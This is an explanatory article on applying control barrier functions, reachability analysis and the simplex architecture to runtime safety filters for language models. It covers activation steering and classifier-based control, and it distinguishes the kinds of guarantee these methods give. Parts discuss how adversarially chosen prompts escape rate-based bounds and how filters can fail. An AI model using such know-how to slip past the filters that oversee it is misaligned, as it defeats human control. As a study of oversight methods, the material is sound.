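# Can control-theoretic safety filters guarantee the behaviour of language models at runtime?

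## What would it mean to guarantee a language model's behaviour while it runs?

A safety filter monitors a running system, passes a proposed input if it is safe, and otherwise replaces it with a safe one. Control engineers put such filters around cars, aircraft and robots, and for many of these machines they can prove that the filter works. Since 2024 researchers have tried to apply the same mathematics to large language models, the systems behind chatbots and AI agents. Most of their methods edit the numbers inside the model as it generates text, while others edit the choice of the next word or whole turns of a conversation. Whether the proofs also hold for language models depends on exactly what they prove. Understanding that requires some knowledge of how a language model produces text and what control engineers mean by "safe".

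### How a language model produces text

A language model predicts the next token, which is a word or piece of a word, from the tokens before it. The textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) uses the example "So long and thanks for". The model in the example gives "all" a probability of 0.44, "the" 0.33, "your" 0.15 and "that" 0.08. A program then draws one token at random according to these probabilities, which is called sampling. It adds the token to the context and runs the model again. If it drew "all", the model now gives "the" a probability of 0.77. The program repeats this loop many times to produce a long answer.

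The random draw of each word matters for safety because the same prompt can lead to different answers, and each word drawn changes the probabilities of all the words after it. A guarantee about the text therefore has to cover unlucky draws too.

Current language models mostly compute these probabilities with a transformer, a neural network that consists of a stack of layers. For each token the transformer keeps a long vector of numbers, the hidden state (also called an activation), and each layer adds something to it. In the notation of *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (2026), layer $\ell$ does this:

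$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \Delta_\ell^{\text{attention}} + \Delta_\ell^{\text{feed-forward}}$$

The feed-forward part processes each token's vector separately. Attention is the only component that brings in information from earlier tokens (Jurafsky and Martin, 2025). The layer computes a "key" and a "value" from each token's hidden state, and a "query" from the current token's. It compares the query with the keys of the current token and all earlier ones, turns the results into weights that add up to one, and uses those weights to sum the values. In "The chicken didn't cross the road because it", the vector for "it" draws most heavily on "chicken" and "road". After the last layer (the 96th in the largest version of GPT-3), the model rescales the final vector and multiplies it by a matrix to get a score for each token in its vocabulary. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities.

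A token's keys and values depend only on that token and the ones before it, so they stay the same once the model has computed them. The software that runs the model therefore stores them in a cache instead of recomputing them for each new token. The next token depends on this whole cache as well as on the newest token, so the latest hidden state at a single layer is only a small part of what determines the model's future output. If somebody edits a hidden state at a middle layer, the layers above compute different keys and values from it, which enter the cache and affect every later token even if the editing has stopped.

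### Where one can intervene

A filter could act at several points during generation. It can change a hidden state between two layers, or change the token probabilities just before the model samples the next token, for instance by setting some of them to zero. It can also wait for a complete message and replace it before the user sees it. For example, *Human-AI Safety* (2024) sketches a dialogue in which a filter should alter the assistant's advice so that it specifies a microwave-safe bowl. When the model works as an agent, a filter can inspect each tool call before it runs. A tool call is a request that makes outside software do something, such as search the web or query a database. A filter that acts later is closer to the model's effects on the world but has less room for small adjustments.

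Changing hidden states has attracted the most control theory, and it grew out of a cruder technique, activation steering with a fixed vector. *Where Steering Signals Come From* (2026) gives the rule as

$$\tilde{h} = h + \alpha v$$

where $h$ is the hidden state at some chosen layer, $v$ is the steering vector and $\alpha$ sets the strength. A simple way to get $v$ is to run the model on two contrasting prompts, say "hate" and "love", and subtract one set of hidden states from the other.

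An early paper on the method, *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering* (2023), examined where the effect of an "Anger minus Calm" vector came from. When added at layer 20, the difference between the two words' input vectors, taken before any layer had processed them, had at most a very small effect on how angry the text was. A difference taken just before layer 2 had a much larger effect, and the normal steering vector had a larger one still. So most of the vector's useful content comes from the model's processing of the words.

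Papers differ on when to add the vector. *A Comparative Analysis of Sparse Autoencoder and Activation Difference* (2025) compares adding the same vector at every step with weakening it as the text goes on. *Strengthening Target-Language Features* (2026) adds it once, at the last position of the prompt, so it can affect later text only through the cache and the words already generated.

None of these schedules depends on whether the push is needed. Suppose a classifier gives each hidden state a toxicity score, the limit is 2, and the vector lowers the score by 3. A hidden state that scores 1 is already within the limit, so moving it to −2 may spoil the text for no gain. One that scores 6 moves to 3, which is still over the limit. *LiSeCo* (Cheng and Amo Alonso, 2024) uses "steering" only for pushes like these and "control" for methods that enforce a stated range. A controller in this sense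 would leave the first hidden state alone and lower the second one's score by exactly 4.

### The control engineer's vocabulary

A car that brakes automatically as it approaches a stationary lorry illustrates the basic terms. The *state* is the set of quantities that, together with the future inputs, determine how the system will evolve. Here, those are the gap to the lorry and the car's speed. The *dynamics* are the rule that gives the next state from the present state and the inputs, here the mechanics of a braking car. The *control input* is what the filter can set, here the brake and the throttle. A *disturbance* is an influence the filter does not choose, such as a wet road.

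To avoid a crash, the car must keep a gap large enough to stop in, because a gap above zero may already be too small. At 20 metres per second, with brakes that slow the car by 8 metres per second every second, stopping takes 20²/(2 × 8) = 25 metres. At a gap of 24 metres, the car has not yet crashed, but a collision is already unavoidable. The fundamental problem of the field, according to *Human-AI Safety*, is that actions that break no rule now can lead to states from which failure is unavoidable.

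The *safe set*, the set of states in which the system has to stay, must therefore be smaller. We can define it as every combination of gap and speed in which the gap is at least the stopping distance. While the gap is larger than the stopping distance, the filter leaves the driver's pedal movements unchanged. When the two are equal, the filter brakes fully. At speed $v$, both then shrink by $v$ metres per second, so the car halts just short of the lorry. With this filter the safe set has *forward invariance*, meaning that a car that starts in the set never leaves it.

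That short argument is a proof, but it depends on the sensors measuring the gap and speed correctly and the brakes working as well as the formula assumes. On a wet road that allows braking at only 5 metres per second every second, stopping takes 40 metres, so the engineer has to choose a worst case beforehand and design for it. The proof does not require any knowledge of the driver. *Stability Mechanisms for Predictive Safety Filters* (Milios, Wabersich and colleagues, 2024) presents filters as a way to let both humans and potentially unsafe learned controllers operate safety-critical machines, and demonstrates its own filter on a driver-assistance task.

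One can rarely work out a real system's safe set on paper. *Safety with Agency* (2025) lists several families of methods for building filters, and notes that the computation gets hard when the state has many dimensions and the dynamics are complex. One family uses control barrier functions, which limit how fast a safety score may fall. A related design, the simplex architecture, switches to a simpler, trusted controller before the system becomes unsafe.

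For a language model, it is less obvious what the state, dynamics and control input are. *When control meets large language models* (Nosrati, Tepljakov and colleagues, 2026), a review of the field, describes a version in which the state is the whole sequence of tokens so far. At each step, the control input is either a token imposed from outside or nothing, in which case the model adds a token it samples itself. Unlike a car's state, this one gets longer at every step. Cheng and Amo Alonso instead treat each layer as a time step. The state is the hidden state after a layer, the next layer supplies the dynamics, and the control input is a vector added between them. In a dialogue, one step can also be a whole turn. A proof that one of these three systems stays in its safe set does not automatically apply to the others.

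### Why the approach appeals

A filter leaves the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, unchanged. Changing the weights affects every later conversation. Nosrati and colleagues list unintended side effects among the risks of editing them. An operator can adjust a filter's limits between requests, or switch it off.

A good filter also does nothing most of the time. When Cheng and Amo Alonso ran their controller on prompts that would have led to harmless text anyway, it made no corrections. The text stayed about as natural as it was without the controller, measured by its probability under a second language model. A short formula gives the correction, so computing it takes almost no time.

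Safety filters are attractive mainly because they can come with proofs. Nobody can analyse a model with billions of weights line by line, but a filter may be simple enough to analyse. If a proof covers every input that could be proposed to the filter, it holds however strange or hostile the source of those inputs is. Testing alone cannot offer this, because it covers only a sample of the possible inputs.

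### Four claims that go by the name of guarantee

People use "guarantee" to mean a theorem about an idealised model, a theorem about a classifier's score, a bound on the probability of harm, or a low failure rate in tests. These differ greatly in how useful they are to someone affected by the output, so it matters which of the four a method provides.

A theorem about an idealised model holds exactly only for that model's equations. Nosrati and colleagues describe a theorem about self-attention in which someone places $k$ tokens of their choice in front of a fixed text to make a single attention layer produce a certain output. The theorem gives a condition under which no choice of those tokens will work. The condition gets harder to meet in proportion to $k$, so longer prompts leave fewer outputs provably out of reach. The theorem may well be a useful guide to what a working model does, but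 it doesn't prove anything about that model, which stacks dozens of such layers with other components in between.

A theorem about a classifier's score applies to the real model as it runs, but it covers only a measurement made on that model. Cheng and Amo Alonso train a small linear classifier at each layer to predict from the hidden state how toxic the text is, then compute the smallest change to the hidden state that brings the prediction into the allowed range. This guarantees the score for any prompt, but it doesn't guarantee the text, because the classifiers can be wrong. On held-out examples they were right about 90% of the time for toxicity and about 80% for sentiment. Cheng and Amo Alonso also prove that controlling the score would control the text if, at every point in the space of hidden states, the classifier gave the same number as running the remaining layers and scoring the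 output. They say that assumptions this strong rarely hold in practice.

Tests can show how far the score and the text differ. In one test, the controller had to make models continue English prompts in Spanish, and a separate classifier judged the result. For Gemma 2, a small Google model, the average probability that the output was Spanish was 0.91 on text like the training data and 0.29 on snippets of computer code. For Mistral 7B, from the French company Mistral, it fell only from 0.99 to 0.93. The same formula applied in all four cases. A low failure rate in tests is thus evidence about the actual output, which neither kind of theorem provides, but only for the models and prompts tested.

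A bound on the probability of harm would be the most useful of the four to an operator. For example, it might state that at most one response in a thousand is harmful for prompts from a given source. Ordinary statistics can turn test results into such a bound. If 1,000 independently drawn prompts produce no harmful response, the true rate is below about 0.3%, with 95% confidence. The toxicity test on Llama 3 by Cheng and Amo Alonso used 186 prompts. Even with no toxic responses, a test of that size would only support a bound of about 1.6%, and their controller did not prevent every toxic response.

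A probabilistic guarantee can be about an event other than harm. Nosrati and colleagues, for example, call a model "$k$–$\epsilon$ controllable" if prompts of at most $k$ tokens can produce the desired output in all but a fraction $\epsilon$ of the cases in a dataset. Even a bound on the probability of harm holds only for prompts from the same source as the test prompts. Attackers search for prompts that produce harmful responses, so a rate measured on ordinary users' prompts does not limit the attack success rate, which is the share of adversarial attempts that obtain a harmful response.

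## How does a control barrier function keep a system safe?

A control barrier function turns the claim that a system will never leave its safe set into an inequality that a filter can check at each moment. This works because of a theorem about boundaries that Mitio Nagumo published in 1942.

### Nagumo's condition

Take a system without inputs, whose state $x$ changes at the rate $\dot x = f(x)$. A score $h(x)$ describes the safe set. It is positive inside the set, zero on the boundary and negative outside. (Control engineers use the letter $h$ for this score, which has nothing to do with the hidden state $h$ of a language model.) Nagumo proved that every trajectory that starts in the set stays in it if and only if the score is not falling at any point of the boundary:

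$$\dot h(x) = \nabla h(x)\cdot f(x) \ge 0 \quad \text{wherever } h(x) = 0$$

The gradient $\nabla h(x)$ measures how strongly the score responds to each component of the state, so its product with $f(x)$ is the rate at which the score changes as the system moves. To leave the safe set, the state would have to cross the boundary while its score was falling, which the condition rules out.

The theorem also requires the gradient to be nonzero everywhere on the boundary. Suppose the score is $h = x^3$ and $x$ falls steadily by 1 per second. The score then changes at the rate $-3x^2$, which is zero at the boundary $x = 0$. The inequality holds there, but $x$ still becomes negative.

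Nagumo's theorem lets the engineer check individual points instead of working out every possible trajectory. *Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions* (Wang, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) gives the version for a system with inputs. Some choice of inputs can keep the state in the set for ever if and only if, at every boundary point, at least one allowed input stops the score from falling.

### The barrier inequality

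A filter built directly from this condition would pass every input until the state reached the boundary, then switch to an input that stops the score from falling. Wang and colleagues warn that such a switch can make a machine move erratically if the main controller keeps driving it back to the boundary. By contrast, early definitions of a control barrier function did not let the score fall anywhere in the set, according to the history in *Control Barrier Functions* (Ames, Coogan and colleagues, 2019). A car whose score was its distance from an obstacle could therefore never get closer to it. The modern definition, introduced in 2014 and later refined, lets the score fall, but more slowly the closer it is to zero.

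The definition applies to systems whose dynamics have the form

$$\dot x = f(x) + g(x)\,u$$

where $u$ is the control input, $f$ is what the system does when the input is zero, and $g$ describes how the input pushes the state. The score then changes at the rate $\nabla h \cdot f + \nabla h \cdot g\,u$, which engineers abbreviate to $L_f h + L_g h\,u$. The function $h$ is a control barrier function if, at every state in the safe set, some allowed input satisfies

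$$L_f h(x) + L_g h(x)\,u \;\ge\; -c\,h(x)$$

for a fixed positive number $c$. If $c$ is 1 per second, a score of 10 may fall by at most 10 per second, a score of 1 by at most 1 per second, and a score of 0 not at all. Instead of $c\,h$, Ames and colleagues allow any increasing function of the score that is zero at zero.

The proof of forward invariance takes a few lines. Suppose that a filter always chooses an input that satisfies the inequality, so that $\dot h + c\,h \ge 0$ at all times. Then

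$$\frac{d}{dt}\left(e^{ct}h\right) = e^{ct}\left(\dot h + c\,h\right) \ge 0$$

so the quantity $e^{ct}h$ never decreases, and therefore

$$h(x(t)) \ge e^{-ct}\,h(x(0))$$

If the score starts positive, the right-hand side stays positive, and the state never reaches the boundary. If the score starts at zero, the inequality reduces to Nagumo's condition, and his theorem completes the proof. This second case requires the gradient to be nonzero on the boundary. *Control Barrier Function Based Quadratic Programs for Safety Critical Systems* (Ames, Xu and colleagues, 2016) stated the result without this requirement, and the 2019 overview points out the omission.

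The filter's output must also vary smoothly enough as the state changes. If it jumps, the equations may not have a well-defined solution for the theorem to apply to. *Robustness of Control Barrier Functions for Safety Critical Control* (Xu, Tabuada and colleagues, 2016) gives conditions under which the output is smooth enough.

The 2019 overview by Ames and colleagues includes a converse. If the safe set is closed and bounded, the gradient of $h$ is not zero on the set's boundary, and some well-behaved controller can keep the state inside, then $h$ satisfies the inequality for some increasing function of the score. The inequality therefore excludes no safe set that meets these conditions, and the difficulty lies in finding such a set.

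### The smallest correction

Several inputs usually satisfy the inequality at a given state. The filter takes the one closest to the input $u_0$ that the driver or the main controller proposed:

$$\min_u \; \|u - u_0\|^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad L_f h + L_g h\,u \ge -c\,h$$

Engineers call this kind of problem a quadratic program. The inequality is linear in $u$, so it cuts the space of inputs in two along a flat surface, with the permitted inputs on one side. A proposal on the permitted side passes unchanged. Otherwise the filter moves the proposal straight to the nearest point on the surface. Let

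$$s = L_f h + L_g h\,u_0 + c\,h$$

which is negative when the proposal breaks the inequality. If the size of the input has no limit and $L_g h$ is not zero, the answer is

$$u = u_0 + \frac{\max(0,\,-s)}{\|L_g h\|^2}\,(L_g h)^{\top}$$

A simple example is a point on a line that must stay at or above zero, so $h = x$. The filter sets the point's velocity, so $\dot x = u$. Then $L_f h = 0$ and $L_g h = 1$, and with $c = 1$ the inequality becomes $u \ge -x$. Suppose the proposed velocity at $x = 2$ is −3. This gives $s = -3 + 2 = -1$, so the filter adds 1 and the point moves at −2. A proposed velocity of −1 would have passed unchanged. With $c = 2$, the limit at this position would be −4, so the filter would also have allowed −3.

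If the proposal stays at −3, the filter keeps correcting it and the point follows $x(t) = 2e^{-t}$. The point is at 0.74 after one second and 0.10 after three, and it gets arbitrarily close to zero without reaching it. Singh, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Enforcing a Strict Safety Margin in LLM Text Generation*, object to this behaviour in filters for language models because text can stay formally within a toxicity limit while its score approaches that limit, which leaves little room for errors in the model or the classifier.

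In practice the computation is fast. The 2019 overview describes a rebuilt Segway, a two-wheeled vehicle that falls over unless its motors keep balancing it. The filter had to keep it within 15 degrees of upright, using motor voltages between −15 and 15 volts. Solving the quadratic program took 0.4 milliseconds on average on a small onboard computer. When the experimenters commanded the Segway to lean further than 15 degrees, it stayed within the limit only with the filter on. The filter also kept it upright after a kick that toppled it when the filter was off. *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (2026) applied control barrier functions to an F-16 jet.

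A control barrier function can keep a system safe without ensuring that it completes its task. A filter of this kind can create new resting points, where its correction cancels the main controller's push. *Control Barrier Function based Quadratic Programs Introduce Undesirable Asymptotically Stable Equilibria* (2020) concerns resting points that also attract the system from nearby states, so a robot can get stuck at one while remaining safe.

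### When a constraint is not a barrier

The car approaching a stationary lorry must keep the gap $d$ at or above zero. The gap is a *constraint function*, which is non-negative on acceptable states and negative on the others. But a controller may be unable to keep a constraint function non-negative, in which case the function is not a barrier.

The 2019 overview gives a way to turn a constraint function into a barrier. Choose an evasive manoeuvre, work out what would happen if the system began it now, and let $h$ be the lowest value that the constraint function would reach. For the car, the manoeuvre is to brake as hard as possible, and the lowest gap is the present gap minus the stopping distance. At speed $v$, with brakes that can slow the car by $a$, that gives

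$$h = d - \frac{v^2}{2a}$$

Ames and colleagues used a function of the same form in 2016 to keep a car in its lane, replacing the gap with the distance to the edge of the lane and $v$ with the sideways speed.

To check that this is a barrier, suppose that the car brakes at a rate $b$, which can be anything up to $a$. The gap shrinks at the rate $v$ and the speed falls at the rate $b$, so

$$\dot h = -v\left(1 - \frac{b}{a}\right)$$

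Full braking makes this zero. At every state with $h \ge 0$, the car therefore has an allowed input that satisfies the barrier inequality.

Suppose the gap is 50 metres on the wet road, where the brakes slow the car by only 5 metres per second every second. At 20 metres per second the car can stop in 40 metres, so the margin $h$ is 10 metres. At 25 metres per second it needs 62.5 metres, so $h$ is −12.5. The constraint function is 50 in both cases, but the faster car will hit the lorry in less than three seconds, at about 11 metres per second, even if it brakes fully at once.

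The constant $c$ decides how early the filter acts. For the slower car, the barrier inequality works out as

$$b \ge a\left(1 - \frac{c\,h}{v}\right)$$

With $c = 1$ per second, this requires braking at 2.5, half the brakes' maximum, although 10 metres of margin remain. With $c = 2$, the filter would still let the car coast. With a very large $c$, the filter does almost nothing until the margin is nearly gone, then brakes fully.

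A system can satisfy a constraint now and still be unable to avoid violating it later. A toxicity classifier with a threshold gives a constraint function on a language model's states. Whether that function is also a barrier depends on the model's dynamics and on what the filter is allowed to change, so even a perfectly accurate classifier may not provide one.

Familiar safety rules can fail the test too. In their 2016 paper, Ames and colleagues simulated a cruise control that had to stay at least 1.8 seconds' travel behind the car in front, so $h = d - 1.8v$. Their filter worked, and the car settled at the speed of the slower car ahead. But it sometimes accelerated and braked too hard for passengers' comfort, because the first version didn't limit the force at the wheels. Limiting that force changes which states are safe. A car approaching a stationary lorry at 20 metres per second reaches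 the edge of the 1.8-second rule when it is 36 metres away. To stop the score from falling, it would have to brake at 20/1.8, or about 11 metres per second every second, more than twice what the wet road allows. The 2016 paper therefore replaces the simple rule with a barrier that accounts for the available force.

### When the input acts late

Using the gap itself as $h$ also fails for another reason. The gap changes at the rate $-v$, and the braking rate $b$ does not appear in that expression. Braking changes the speed, and only the speed changes the gap. One has to differentiate the gap twice before the input shows up:

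$$\dot d = -v, \qquad \ddot d = b$$

Engineers call the number of differentiations the *relative degree*, which is two here. When it is higher than one, $L_g h$ is zero everywhere, so the formula for the smallest correction does not work.

The standard remedy is a *high-order* control barrier function. For relative degree two, one defines a second score

$$h_1 = \dot h + c_1 h$$

and applies the barrier inequality to $h_1$ with a constant $c_2$. As long as $h_1$ stays non-negative, $\dot h \ge -c_1 h$, which is the barrier inequality for the original score. The original score then stays non-negative as well, provided that both scores are non-negative at the start.

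For the gap, $h_1 = c_1 d - v$, and the filter has to brake at

$$b \ge (c_1 + c_2)\,v - c_1 c_2\,d$$

This method fully solves the problem if braking is unlimited, but it can fail with real brakes. Suppose both constants are 0.5 per second, and the gap is again 50 metres and the speed 25 metres per second. Then $h_1 = 25 - 25 = 0$, so the state counts as safe. But the method requires braking of 12.5 metres per second squared and the brakes can deliver only 5, so the car crashes. Reducing $c_1$ to 0.2 keeps the required braking within the limit at all speeds up to 25 metres per second. However, a car travelling at 20 metres per second must then stay at least 100 metres away, although it could stop in 40.

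Wang and colleagues found the same fault when they simulated a car on a race track. Because the high-order method did not account for bounds on the inputs, it classified many states as safe from which no allowed steering or acceleration could have kept the car within its limits.

Relative degree two also comes up in language models. *Stopping LLMs from Going Rogue* by Silvestre, Rodríguez Abella and Tabuada (2025) describes a filter that acts on the first token, while the safety score depends on the last one, so the input affects the score only after passing through the model's dynamics. Even the second score may not respond to the input in every state. Singh and colleagues note that the filter has no control authority where the input's coefficient in the inequality is zero. The inequality then holds only if the system satisfies it without the filter's help. For the braking car, the coefficient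 of $b$ in $\dot h$ is $v/a$, which is zero only when the car is standing still and so can't run into the lorry. For a language model, we can't be sure in advance that the coefficient is zero only in safe states.

### Systems that move in steps

Whether one counts layers, tokens or dialogue turns, a language model moves in steps. The natural form of the dynamics is then $x_{k+1} = F(x_k, u_k)$, where $k$ counts the steps. A function $h$ is a discrete-time control barrier function if, at every safe state, some allowed input gives

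$$h(x_{k+1}) \ge \gamma\,h(x_k)$$

for a fixed number $\gamma$ that is at least 0 and less than 1. With $\gamma = 0.8$, a score of 10 may fall to 8 in one step and to 6.4 in the next. *Safe Polytope-in-Polytope Motion Planning and Control with Control Barrier Functions* (2026) uses this condition with the letter $\gamma$ standing for what is $1 - \gamma$ here, so the meaning of "a large gamma" varies between papers. In the form above, a value near 1 keeps the state away from the boundary for longer, while a value of 0 permits any step that ends inside the safe set.

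The proof is even shorter than in continuous time. Applying the inequality $k$ times gives

$$h(x_k) \ge \gamma^k\,h(x_0)$$

and the right-hand side is non-negative if the start was safe. The inequality is also useful after an accident. If some disturbance has pushed the score to −8 and inputs that satisfy the inequality still exist out there, then with $\gamma = 0.5$ the score is at least −4 after one step, −2 after two and −1 after three. *Shield Model Predictive Path Integral* (2023) proves both the invariance and this gradual return. The return does depend on the existence of those inputs. The car that needs 62.5 metres and has 50 cannot raise its score by braking.

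Nagumo's condition doesn't work for a system that moves in steps, because the state can jump over the boundary without ever being on it. The point at $x = 2$ with a velocity of −3 is at −1 one second later, so a computer that measures its position only once a second never records it at zero. A discrete-time filter needs the function $F$ to predict where the next step will end.

Prediction also makes the optimisation harder. In continuous time the input enters the inequality linearly, so the smallest correction has a simple formula. In discrete time the input passes through $F$ and then through $h$. According to Wang and colleagues, this generally produces a nonlinear problem rather than a quadratic program. A solver may then miss the smallest correction, or fail to find a permitted input even when one exists.

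A safety proof in continuous time may not hold when the filter runs on a computer, because a computer holds each input fixed until its next update. For the point at $x = 2$, the continuous-time filter with $c = 1$ permits a velocity of −2. If the computer holds that velocity for half a second, the point moves to 1, which is still in the safe set. If the computer holds it for one and a half seconds, the point moves to −1, outside the safe set, even though the input satisfied the inequality when the filter chose it. In this example, the continuous-time filter is safe only if it updates at least once a second.

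### Computing the largest safe set

The evasive-manoeuvre method gives a safe set that depends on the manoeuvre. A driver who only considers braking will write off states from which swerving would have saved the car. *Reachability analysis* removes this dependence by considering every possible sequence of inputs. If $\ell(x)$ is the constraint function, the method computes

$$V(x) = \max_{\text{inputs}} \; \min_{\text{times}} \; \ell(x(t))$$

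which is the lowest value that the constraint function will reach if the system starts at $x$ and does the best it can from then on. The states with $V(x) \ge 0$ form the largest set that any controller can keep safe. From every other state, failure is certain whatever the inputs. For the car that can only brake, no sequence of inputs beats full braking, so $V$ is the same function as $d - v^2/(2a)$ while the car is moving.

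When no such formula exists, a computer can find $V$ by working backwards. For a system that moves in steps, $V$ satisfies

$$V(x) = \min\left\{\ell(x),\; \max_u V(F(x,u))\right\}$$

The equation sets a state's value to the smaller of its current distance from violation and the highest value among the states it can reach next. The computer lays a grid over all states, starts with $V = \ell$ and applies the equation repeatedly until the values stop changing. States from which failure is unavoidable in one step drop below zero first, then those from which it is unavoidable in two steps, and so on.

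The 2019 overview explains that using only the Segway's 15-degree limit on lean angle as the barrier would have ignored the limits on motor voltage, speed and how fast the vehicle tips, and that a Segway that is still upright but tipping quickly may be impossible to save. The engineers instead ran a reachability analysis on a grid of 75 × 75 × 75 states, about 420,000 in all, and fitted a polynomial to the resulting safe set so that the filter could evaluate it quickly.

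That system had three state variables. The race-track car of Wang and colleagues had five, and its grid needed about 159 million points. The number of points grows exponentially with the number of variables, and Wang and colleagues put the practical limit on standard hardware at about six variables. The hidden state of a single token in a large language model typically has thousands of components. A grid with only two values for each of a thousand of these components would have more points than there are atoms in the observable universe.

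Almost all the computation goes into constructing the function beforehand. Once it exists, a filter can evaluate it with about as little computation as any other barrier, as Schoellig, Müller and colleagues (2026) observe in *A Decade of Learning-Based Control*. For systems with many dimensions, Wang and colleagues recommend training a neural network to approximate a barrier or the function $V$. That makes the computation feasible, but the theorem still requires the inequality to hold at every safe state, and a network that satisfies it at a million sampled states may violate it at others. A compromise is to plan ahead while the system runs. The predictive filters that Schoellig and colleagues describe pass an input only if they can find a short plan from the resulting state to a small set that engineers already know to be safe. This avoids computing the large safe set, but it requires an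 accurate model of the dynamics and a known safe set that the system can reach.

### What the theorem needs

The guarantee depends on seven conditions. A system that fails one of them may still behave well, but the proof no longer shows that it will.

1. The designer knows the dynamics, up to an error of bounded size. A small error does limited damage. Suppose that wrong predictions can lower the next score by at most $e$ compared with what the filter expected. The score then stays above $-e/(1-\gamma)$ instead of above zero. With $e = 0.1$ this floor is −0.2 for $\gamma = 0.5$ and −1 for $\gamma = 0.9$. *Latent Representations for Control Design with Provable Stability and Safety Guarantees* (2025) proves a bound of this kind for barriers on a learned, compressed description of the state. Without a limit on the error there is no floor at all.

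2. The filter can measure the state. A car that misjudges the gap by 15 metres will compute a margin of 10 when the true margin is −5. Measurement-robust barrier functions allow for sensor errors, provided that the errors have a known bound.

3. The safe set is a function of that same state. If what matters depends on something outside the state, such as whether the lorry is carrying explosives, the filter can keep $h$ non-negative for ever without protecting anyone from it.

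4. At every state in the safe set, some allowed input satisfies the barrier inequality. This separates a barrier from a mere constraint function, and it is the condition that limits on the inputs most often break.

5. Disturbances stay within a bound that the designer fixed beforehand. Robust barrier functions then guarantee safety against the worst disturbance within the bound, while stochastic ones replace certainty with a probability.

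6. The system starts in the safe set. A filter switched on when the car is doing 25 metres per second, 50 metres from the lorry, has nothing to preserve.

7. The filter updates fast enough for the continuous-time proof to carry over, or the proof is a discrete-time one that covers the steps the system really takes. For a physical machine, it must also cover what happens between the steps.

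## How does the simplex architecture make an untrusted controller safe?

The hardest part of using a control barrier function is finding one. The simplex architecture, the best-known design for runtime assurance, instead relies on a simple controller that engineers often already have and trust to get the system out of danger. A monitor lets an untrusted controller run the system only while the trusted one could still take over and recover.

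### Guarding a complex component with a simple one

In *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity* (2001), the standard source for the idea, the computer scientist Lui Sha proposed guarding a complex software component with a simple one. Sha offered this as an alternative to including several differently built versions of the same component, questioning the belief of many engineers that doing so makes software more robust.

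*Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns* (Sha, 2008) illustrates the principle with sorting. Bubble sort is slow but simple enough to verify, while a faster, more complicated program may contain errors. A small verified program lets the fast one rearrange the items in a list but not add, delete or change any. It then checks in a single pass that the result is in order. If the fast program gives a wrong answer or takes too long, bubble sort sorts the list instead. The output is always correct, even if a person sorting by hand replaces the fast program.

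A steering command is harder to check than a sorted list, because there may be no way to tell whether it is the right one. Sha therefore has the monitor check what state the command would put the system in. The monitor rejects the command if the simple controller might be unable to cope with that state, and otherwise accepts it. Sha's practical example is the Boeing 777, which has a sophisticated flight controller and a second one based on the control laws of the older 747. The sophisticated controller should keep the aircraft within the range of conditions that the older laws can handle.

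### The three parts and the switching rule

*Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021), a review of the field, describes the three parts of a simplex system. The *advanced controller* performs the system's task. It may be a neural network, a complicated program or a human pilot, and nobody has verified it. The *backup controller* only has to keep the system safe. The *decision module* chooses which controller's input reaches the machine once per control period.

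The choice of controller depends on the *recoverable set*, which contains every state from which the backup controller would keep the system safe forever if it took over and stayed in control. For a car whose backup controller brakes fully, these are the states where the gap is at least the stopping distance.

The decision module predicts the state that the proposed input will produce at the end of the control period. It checks this state rather than the present one because it cannot intervene again until the period ends. If the predicted state is recoverable, the module applies the proposed input. Otherwise it hands control to the backup at once.

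The safety proof is an induction over control periods. Let $R$ be the recoverable set, $x_k$ the state at the start of period $k$, $F$ the dynamics and $b(x)$ the backup's input at state $x$. The system starts in $R$. Suppose $x_k$ is in $R$ and the advanced controller proposes $u_k$.

- If the module accepts $u_k$, it has predicted that $F(x_k, u_k)$ is in $R$, so $x_{k+1}$ is in $R$.
- If the module rejects $u_k$, the next state is $F(x_k, b(x_k))$. The backup could recover from $x_k$ and has now completed the first step of that recovery. It can still carry out the rest, so $x_{k+1}$ is again in $R$.

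Every $x_k$ is therefore in $R$, which contains no unsafe states. The argument assumes nothing about how the advanced controller chose $u_k$.

Suppose an aircraft must stay above 150 metres and is sinking at 200 metres per second. Its backup manoeuvre is a pull-up that reduces the sink rate by 40 metres per second every second. The aircraft loses 200²/(2 × 40) = 500 metres of height during the pull-up, so at this sink rate it can recover from 650 metres or higher. The control period is half a second.

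At 800 metres, the autopilot proposes to hold the dive. This would take the aircraft to 700 metres in half a second, so the module allows it. At 700 metres, the autopilot proposes the same. This would take the aircraft to 600 metres, so the backup takes over and the aircraft levels out at 200 metres. A module that checked only the present state would have accepted 700 metres and let the dive continue to 600 metres, and the pull-up would have ended at 100 metres.

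The module's decision depends on the autopilot's proposal as well as the aircraft's height. Suppose that at 800 metres the autopilot had proposed steepening the dive, so that the sink rate rose steadily to 210 metres per second. The aircraft would have dropped to 697.5 metres. Pulling up from that sink rate takes 551 metres, so the lowest recoverable height would have been about 701 metres, and the module would have rejected the proposal.

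Phan, Grosu and colleagues, in *Neural Simplex Architecture*, list a cruder test that ignores the controller's proposed action. It shrinks the recoverable set by the most that any input could change the state in one period, and switches to the backup controller as soon as the system leaves the smaller set. If the steeper dive is the worst that the autopilot can command, the backup takes over below about 804 metres at a sink rate of 200. The test needs no prediction at runtime, but it switches earlier than necessary.

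F-16 fighter jets carry a system of this kind, the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS). It repeatedly predicts the path of a fixed recovery manoeuvre, which rolls the wings level and pulls up at 5g, and takes over when that path, with a safety buffer, meets the terrain on its map. Hobbs and colleagues describe an incident over Arizona in May 2016, when a student pilot passed out in a turn at nearly 9g. The aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to under 8,000 in less than ten seconds before Auto GCAS recovered it. According to *Auto GCAS*, a page by the F-16's manufacturer, Lockheed Martin, the system has saved 13 pilots and 12 aircraft.

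According to the US Air Force's Air Combat Command, the system made 1,670 automatic fly-ups in testing without a failure. Even if those fly-ups were a random sample of real emergencies, they would only show that fewer than about 0.2% of fly-ups fail. In civil aviation, an event is "extremely improbable" if it happens about once in a billion flight hours, and no practical test programme could confirm a rate that low. Engineers therefore want proofs, at least for the parts that are simple enough to allow them.

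### Switching compared with continuous adjustment

A barrier filter changes the proposed input as little as its inequality permits, while a simplex system replaces it with the backup's. In the earlier example, the car on the wet road is travelling at 20 metres per second with 10 metres to spare. With $c = 1$, the barrier filter immediately requires half the available braking. A simplex system with a short control period would let the car coast for half a second, until it had used up the 10 metres, and then brake as hard as possible.

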